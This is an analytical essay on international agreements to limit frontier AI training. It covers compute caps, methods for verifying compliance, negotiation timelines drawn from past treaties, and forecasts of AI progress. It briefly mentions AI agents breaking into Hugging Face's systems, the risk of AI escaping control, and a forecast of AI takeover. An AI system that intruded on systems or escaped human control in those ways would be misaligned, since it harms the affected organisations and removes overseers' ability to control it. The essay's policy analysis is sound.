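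| Chips at the site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | Visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 9½ months | Yes, and difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years | Usually, unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 4 weeks | 80 years | Rarely, as its cooling resembles a hospital's |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9½ months | 800 years | No, as it fits in a 12-metre container |

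The strictest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would cap training at 10²⁴ operations and monitor groups of as few as 16 chips. A hidden site of 1,000 chips could break that cap in a month. The same site could not realistically break a cap of 10²⁷, but that cap would permit models trained with fifty times as much compute as GPT-4.

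Satellite images reveal larger data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched such images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are of limited help because a steady 10-megawatt load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill.

Large data centres are easier to find than fishing boats, because they stay in one place and take months to build. But a trawler spotted on radar in a closed area is probably violating the closure, whereas a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Scientists abroad could detect CFC-11 by sampling the air, but a training run releases nothing they could sample. Outsiders therefore need the owner's cooperation to learn what a data centre is being used for.

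### What the chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart describe a form of bookkeeping for this:

1. The operator logs every job, including which chips it used and for how long, and saves copies of the model as training proceeds.
2. For each saved copy, the operator gives inspectors a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy.
3. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the work at random.
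4. A data centre that both sides trust repeats those stretches and reports only whether the results match.
5. Inspectors add up the chip time they cannot confirm and check that it is too little for a forbidden run.

The last step is demanding. In 30 days, 10,000 chips can do about 10²⁵ operations. If inspectors account for 90 per cent of that computing time, the other 10 per cent is enough for about 10²⁴ operations. They could therefore rule out a breach of the higher cap at that site that month, but not of the lower one.

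The fourth step needs computers that neither side suspects the other of rigging. In decades of arms-control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, according to the blog post *If you can't trust then verify*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) describes a method that gets around part of this problem by recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. The recording is raw evidence of how the operator used the chips, and inspectors would still have to check it against the rules.

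Inspectors could learn something about how chips are being used without seeing any code. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer text questions send out very little. An operator could therefore divide its chips into groups of 128 with only slow links between them, which would hinder large training runs but still let the chips answer questions. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon, because it requires only existing equipment, cameras and visits. It will work less well if training comes to need less communication between chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, though those models were far smaller than frontier models.

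Software that monitors power use and network traffic has also identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator was cooperating. A government that wanted to cheat would try to hide its chips or disguise what it was using them for, and researchers have tested few of these methods against a serious attempt to evade them.

Security processors could enforce limits on how a chip is used. They could also do some of the inspectors' work by counting operations or comparing the chip's memory with the declared records. One design adds them to existing chips, inside a sealed box that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a back door in the added hardware.

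Staff might report violations that instruments miss. Only hundreds or thousands of experts can contribute to frontier AI, and a secret project would need some of them. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective for almost any kind of rule. This seems optimistic for a closed state project, since illegal Soviet whaling stayed secret for decades although whole crews knew about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six layers of checks, on the chips, around them and among the staff, so that anyone cheating would have to get past several at once.

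### What is ready now

| Check | What the inspected country must allow | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Reports from factories and owners | Under 1 year |
| Physical counts | Entry to data centres | Under 1 year |
| Satellite search for large sites | Nothing | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of gates and fences | A permanent foreign presence | Under 2 years |
| Location signals | Replies from its chips to foreign servers | 2–4 years |
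| Security processors added to existing chips | Temporary access to the chips | 2–3 years |
| Security features built into new chips | Replacement of its older chips | 5½–8 years |
| Repeating parts of training runs | Use of its code in a trusted data centre | No firm date |

The time estimate for new chips comes from Ansari, who allows 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for them to spread. The other time estimates come from Scher and Thiergart. Most of the checks that could begin soonest require a government to admit foreign inspectors, and better technology would mainly reduce how much those inspectors need to see.

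These lead times run from the start of serious work. Two years after Scher and Thiergart's estimates, the most useful tools have made little visible progress towards deployment. In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip counters and proofs of training as needing research, and found that the checks a treaty would need most were the least mature.

### Inspectors and secrets

Rival governments have accepted intrusive inspection before. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, where they X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors on both sides stayed at the gate, so they could count missiles without learning how the factories made them.

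*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement and found that the strongest inspection system of each kind had no known major failure. But only a few attempts to cheat are known, and an undetected violation would not appear in the record. Weaker, earlier systems did fail. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite regular inspections, because inspectors concentrated on the sites it had declared. A register of AI chips would have the same weakness if inspectors did not also search for hidden chips.

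*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) concludes that the chief barriers to nuclear verification were political. Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests and the Soviet Union offered three. Neither number was based on a scientific finding. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. That summer the governments left underground tests out of the ban, and negotiators finished an agreement covering all other tests in less than two weeks.

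Protecting secrets during inspections is harder for AI than for missiles. An inspector who sees a missile can't leave with a working copy, but a trained model is a file, so anyone who steals the file has a working model. Daley argues that each measure that gives more assurance may also expose more secrets, and that better AI tools for analysing inspection data will worsen this by also revealing things the inspected side never agreed to show.

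Cryptography might ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern methods can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's contents. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, also expects new tools to make rules credible without exposing secrets. Both are right in principle, but Ansari notes that such proofs take too much computing to cover a full training run. In the meantime, governments would have to tolerate some exposure. Baker points out that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that nearly all countries disclose their nuclear power sites.

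Somebody must also be willing to ask for an inspection. Under past treaties, governments had the right to demand a surprise inspection but tended not to use it when the suspect had a powerful protector. The whaling nations likewise suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the rules but did not say so. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes a body modelled on the one that enforces the chemical weapons ban, with inspections that begin automatically when monitoring data look wrong.

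### Smaller runs, copied models and closed military sites

As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models need less compute. If the compute needed falls to a tenth, the cap must too, and a hidden site one tenth the size can then break it in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail. They expect tracking from the factory to hold up better, because it follows each chip wherever it goes. But it cannot account for chips that disappeared before tracking began, so a cap that depends on size alone will eventually fail as compute needs fall, though it could still gain several years.

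Copying is a more immediate limit on what a treaty can do. Once a developer publishes a model or a thief steals one, counting chips in large data centres won't show who is using it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the most capable models in secure, closely monitored data centres. That could work for models nobody has released yet.

Governments are also unlikely to let foreigners into military AI projects. They might instead agree on how many chips each side may keep in closed sites and inspect only what enters and leaves, as they did at the missile factories. The allowance would have to be large enough for the armed forces to accept but too small to train a forbidden model. If the cap on training is low, there may be no allowance that meets both conditions.

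The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability that nobody can count and cap like missiles, and that China would gain from a slowdown because it is behind. The first objection is stronger against limits on capability than against limits on chips, which inspectors can count. Better inspection would not answer the second objection, which is about who would benefit.

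### Would verification hold up an agreement?

Verification will probably delay an AI agreement more than it delayed the ozone or climate treaties, but how much depends on what governments try to limit. A treaty that required a register, visits to the largest data centres and advance notice of big training runs could rely on checks that take less than a year to set up. If governments insist on hardware that can police small training runs, they may wait three to eight years for it.

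In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it did not enter into force until December 1990. American doubts about verification were a main reason for the delay. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the governments then agreed on stricter checks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites this joint experiment as a model for AI. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest in the idea, but the precedent is a good one. Panda proposes a similar exchange between experts. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper by American, Chinese and European researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop checks that both would trust. This work can begin before treaty talks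 do, so it need not prolong them.

Governments could also sign with simple checks and strengthen them later. According to Baker, all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The whaling commission's long dispute over observers is a reason to include the power to add checks in the original agreement, before a cheating member can block them. A chip register is the most urgent of the simple checks, because inspectors may later have to find any chip sold before the register exists.

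## How long an AI agreement might take, set against the pace of AI

Even a quick treaty might come too late for frontier AI, because the models improve so much while governments negotiate. How much time governments could save depends on which stages delayed earlier agreements.

### Where the decades went

The table compares the environmental cases. Times are rounded to the nearest half year, so the rows do not always add up. A dash means the case has no clear starting date before the talks.

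| Agreement | Warning or proposal to talks | Talks | Adoption to entry into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 7½ | 4, with a gap of 1½ | 1½ | 14½ |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 12 | 4, with a gap of 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | – | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Kigali Amendment (HFCs) | – | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | 6 | 8½ | 12½ | 27 |
| UN Fish Stocks Agreement | – | 2½ | 6½ | 8½ |
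| WTO fishing subsidies | – | 20½ | 3 | 24 |
| Bering Sea pollock | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Central Arctic fishing ban | 2 | 7½ | 3½ | 13 |
| Whaling observers | 3 | 14 | 1 | 18 |

For the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, the talks include those on the framework convention, and the gap is the time between the two rounds.

The climate agreements took 11½ years longer than the ozone agreements, although negotiations lasted about four years in both cases. Of the extra time, 4½ years came before the talks, 1½ between the convention and the protocol, and 5½ during ratification. The longest delay for the Law of the Sea Convention also came after its adoption. In five of the ten cases, however, the talks took up most of the time. They lasted longest at the WTO and the whaling commission, where a few unwilling members could hold up the rest.

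For the other five agreements, including the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, most of the delay came before or after the negotiations, so a forecast that covered only the negotiations would have missed it. Three years after the Bletchley summit, AI is still at the stage covered by the first column.

### A forecast of four years

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, forecast how long the United States and China would need to agree on rules for large AI training runs. Guest started with the average duration of past agreements in each of five groups, then weighted the groups.

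| Group of agreements | Weight | Average (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| All agreements among several countries since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Those on security that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest shortened it to four, mainly because fear of a catastrophe should make leaders hurry, and gave a 90 per cent range of two to eight years.

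The inspection agreements raise the average considerably; without them it would be 3.3 years. They are also timed differently, from the day a country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until its inspection agreement took effect, whereas the times for the other groups end at signature. But like other averages of past talks, this average leaves out talks that failed.

The four years begin at what Guest calls a "risk awareness moment", when concern about extreme risks from AI is so high that drastic measures become politically possible. They also apply only if the two governments negotiate seriously, and Guest saw only about a 40 per cent chance of that, even after such a moment in both countries and with a strong push from campaigners. Guest gave a 70 per cent chance that the agreement would be in force, or that states would mostly be following it, within six months of signature. None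 of the ten agreements in the first table entered into force that quickly, although most needed many more ratifications than a deal between two powers would.

Guest did not estimate the chance that four years would be soon enough. Another forecaster later put it at 40 per cent or more, based on a 2023 review of forecasts in which the median date for AI that transforms the economy was 2045.

More than three years later, formal talks have not begun. Washington has probably not had its risk awareness moment, since President Trump was still rejecting global rules in November 2026. If that moment came in January 2027, Guest's central estimate would put a signed agreement in January 2031, with a range of 2029 to 2035.

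Diplomacy has also not followed the route Guest thought most promising, in which the United States would first reach an informal understanding with its allies and then approach China. In 2026 several American allies called for mandatory testing without the United States joining them, while the United States talked to China directly. Direct talks could save time, because two governments have fewer positions to reconcile than two blocs.

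### What happens to AI in the meantime

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a 50 per cent success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers give the same tasks to AI agents and to professionals, time the professionals, and estimate the time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the agents' success rate to those times.

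Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. If the trend continued for *m* months, time horizons would grow by a factor of

2^(*m* / 3.6)

| Length of talks | Doublings | Growth | Time horizon, starting from 27 hours |
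|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (nuclear accident convention after Chernobyl) | 1.4 | 2.6-fold | Nearly 2 working weeks |
| 9½ months (final talks on the Montreal Protocol) | 2.6 | 6-fold | 4 working weeks |
| 2 years (Guest's lower limit) | 6.7 | 100-fold | 16 working months |
| 4 years (Guest's central estimate) | 13.3 | 10,000-fold | 140 working years |

If negotiators worked as fast as those in Montreal, AI models would go from doing three-day tasks to doing month-long ones during the talks. If the talks took four years, the models first discussed would be irrelevant by the end.

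The last row is not a forecast. At Guest's upper limit of eight years, the same formula gives the meaningless result of tasks that would take one person more than a million years. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a 10 per cent change in either direction would put the four-year figure anywhere from about 4,500-fold to 29,000-fold.

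Time horizons are also an imperfect measure of capability. METR's tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and AI agents do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

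A factor of 33 is only five doublings, so if real work followed the same trend from a lower starting point, it would be about a year and a half behind. Naam's stronger objection is that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, diplomats have considerably more time than the table suggests.

No one knows which time horizon would be dangerous, either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who forecast AI progress for the AI Futures Project, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

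### How soon is too late?

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability shortened sharply in November 2026, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and offered a guess that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

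Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

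Others reacted to the same evidence in different ways. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research sooner than before, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still prevent runaway progress afterwards.

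These forecasts deserve some caution, because they moved far in three months and could move back. In August, the most aggressive forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and the group's own model gave a chance of under 4 per cent for such a large acceleration by November. Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

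Suppose talks began in January 2027. At the pace of the nuclear accident convention, an agreement would be in force by July. At Montreal's pace, governments would agree a text in October 2027 but not be bound by it until early 2029. On Guest's central estimate, they would sign in 2031. If Lifland and colleagues are right, only an agreement at the nuclear accident convention's pace is likely to be in time. If superintelligence instead arrives in 2030, a treaty at Montreal's pace would be in force about a year before it.

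Governments could also gain time by slowing AI development before they finish a treaty. If developers worked at half the present pace, four years would bring a 100-fold increase in time horizons instead of a 10,000-fold one. Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. This would require the companies or their governments to trust each other before they had a treaty, a difficulty that appears in models of an AI race.

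### Faster forms of agreement

An informal deal between Washington and Beijing would be the quickest option because it could take effect without a vote in the US Senate, but the next president could drop it. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme restricted one country's work on one technology and had Chinese and Russian support, but the United States abandoned it three years later. Three years of restraint would have done little for the ozone layer, but with AI they could cover the period that forecasters worry about most.

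A formal treaty could save time if states applied it provisionally, before it entered into force. In the Law of the Sea case, this could in principle have saved up to 12½ years. Guest thought that frightened governments might even begin applying a treaty during the talks, to show good faith. But provisional application does not help if a parliament objects to the treaty, and a government may need new laws before it can tell companies what to do.

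Letting governments adjust limits without ratifying them again, as the Montreal Protocol does, would save time in later rounds of negotiation. But Montreal's timetable would be too slow for AI. Its adjustments take effect six months after governments are notified, and in that time AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) would triple at their present pace. Its expert panels can go up to four years between reviews. An AI treaty would probably need a technical body that could change tests and computing limits within weeks, and governments dislike giving outsiders that much power.

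Countries may agree more readily to a temporary agreement. Talks on agreements with an end date have taken about half as long as talks on permanent ones. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) works out how a temporary limit on training compute might end. He surveyed eight treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified the conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only explained how a dissatisfied member could leave.

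Finke proposes the following terms:

1. The limits apply from the start, for five years.
2. During that time, a new organisation proposes the conditions under which members may relax the limits. These must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
3. If the members cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the limits by two years or end the agreement.
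4. A member may withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

This reverses the order of the Vienna Convention on ozone, which began with research and left limits for later. Finke argues that AI develops too fast for governments to go through the first stage without limits. The notice period is based on how quickly a rival outside the agreement could catch up, given that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build.

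Putting off the argument about when to relax the limits should make the agreement easier to sign. The third term is the weak point, because the agreement ends if the members disagree after five years and do not extend it. A government that wants to resume the race therefore only has to block a decision. The WTO's agreement on fishing subsidies has the same problem. A better default, modeled on the Bering Sea pollock treaty, would keep the limits in place until agreed evidence shows that it is safe to lift them. But states might take longer to sign an agreement that is harder to leave.

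### Waiting for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may be possible only after an AI crisis makes inaction too damaging. It cites the nuclear safety conventions that followed Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A crisis shortens the times in the first column of the table above, and may shorten those in the other columns by making it embarrassing to hold out.

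Some crises lead to much less. Governments proposed a pandemic treaty in 2021, during COVID-19, and adopted one with few firm obligations in 2025. This took four years even though the pandemic had killed millions of people and reached nearly every country.

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the better response to the 2008 financial crisis, compared with the pandemic, to four conditions. The financial crisis hurt all the major economies, experts understood how it had spread, central banks and other institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act. In the pandemic, governments argued about where the virus had come from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate.

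An AI crisis might not meet these conditions either. It could hit one country much harder than others, and its cause might be hard to prove or easy to blame on a rival. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 harmed one company. Two months later, 21 governments asked for mandatory testing, but the United States and China did not join them. A larger accident would put more pressure on both countries, but an accident caused by losing control of AI might leave nobody able to respond.

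Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing for a crisis by drafting treaties in advance. States would agree on a draft's purpose, main duties and technical language, and divide it into parts so that leaders could adopt only those that fitted the emergency. The draft could also list "red lines" that would trigger agreed responses, such as reporting a threat.

The Kigali Amendment has been cited as a precedent for preparing a text early, because a proposal existed in 2009 and governments agreed in 2016. But negotiators still needed those seven years to settle dates and money, which shows how little a draft can do alone. The convention that followed Chernobyl was agreed quickly, partly because it required only notification and an existing nuclear agency hosted the talks. A prepared text is therefore most likely to save time on agreements to report incidents, share test results or open sites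 to inspectors. For limits on training, governments would still have to negotiate what each of them gives up.

### Can governments agree before a crisis?

Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that governments will ever agree on limits in advance, because the United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, and neither it nor China wants to show outsiders its most valuable models. He also thinks that slow talks on AI make agreement harder. Each time governments realise that AI matters more than they had thought, they change their aims, and more senior officials take over who do not feel bound by earlier compromises. The European Union's AI Act, which started as a technical law on product safety, nearly failed this way when AI became a major political issue halfway through the process.

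At the present pace, AI could bring several such shocks even during a two-year negotiation. Leicht therefore expects leaders to improvise narrow deals after something has gone wrong, and wants experts to have short, workable proposals ready. A precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the powers signed only when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and America had little need for more ships.

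In September 2026, middle-sized countries made the most specific demands of any governments so far, so Leicht's earlier claim that they knew and cared less about AI than the two leading powers did now looks dated. Leicht's argument about American and Chinese incentives has held up better.

David Manheim, a policy researcher, is more hopeful. He argues that governments rarely know a treaty's rules when they start negotiating, in reply to the common objection that nobody knows what an AI treaty's rules would be. States that share a clear goal work out the details in the talks, and many treaties let them update the rules later. He blames the pandemic treaty's weakness on the lack of such a goal, since governments wanted it to do everything from sharing vaccines to protecting animal health. With nuclear weapons, governments agreed that they wanted to avoid a war, and they kept adding treaties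 as new problems arose.

Manheim is right that unsettled details are no reason to put off talks. But the nuclear record also shows that countries can share a goal and still take years to reach an agreement. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to prevent the use of atomic weapons but disagreed about how, and their first treaty limiting nuclear tests came seventeen years later. Manheim concedes that the world was lucky nuclear weapons spread slowly in those decades.

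Trump and Xi left their "minimum guardrails" for AI undefined in Shenzhen. That is an ordinary way to begin a negotiation if Manheim is right, but Leicht's argument implies that the next jump in AI capability could change what both leaders want before their officials finish defining the guardrails.
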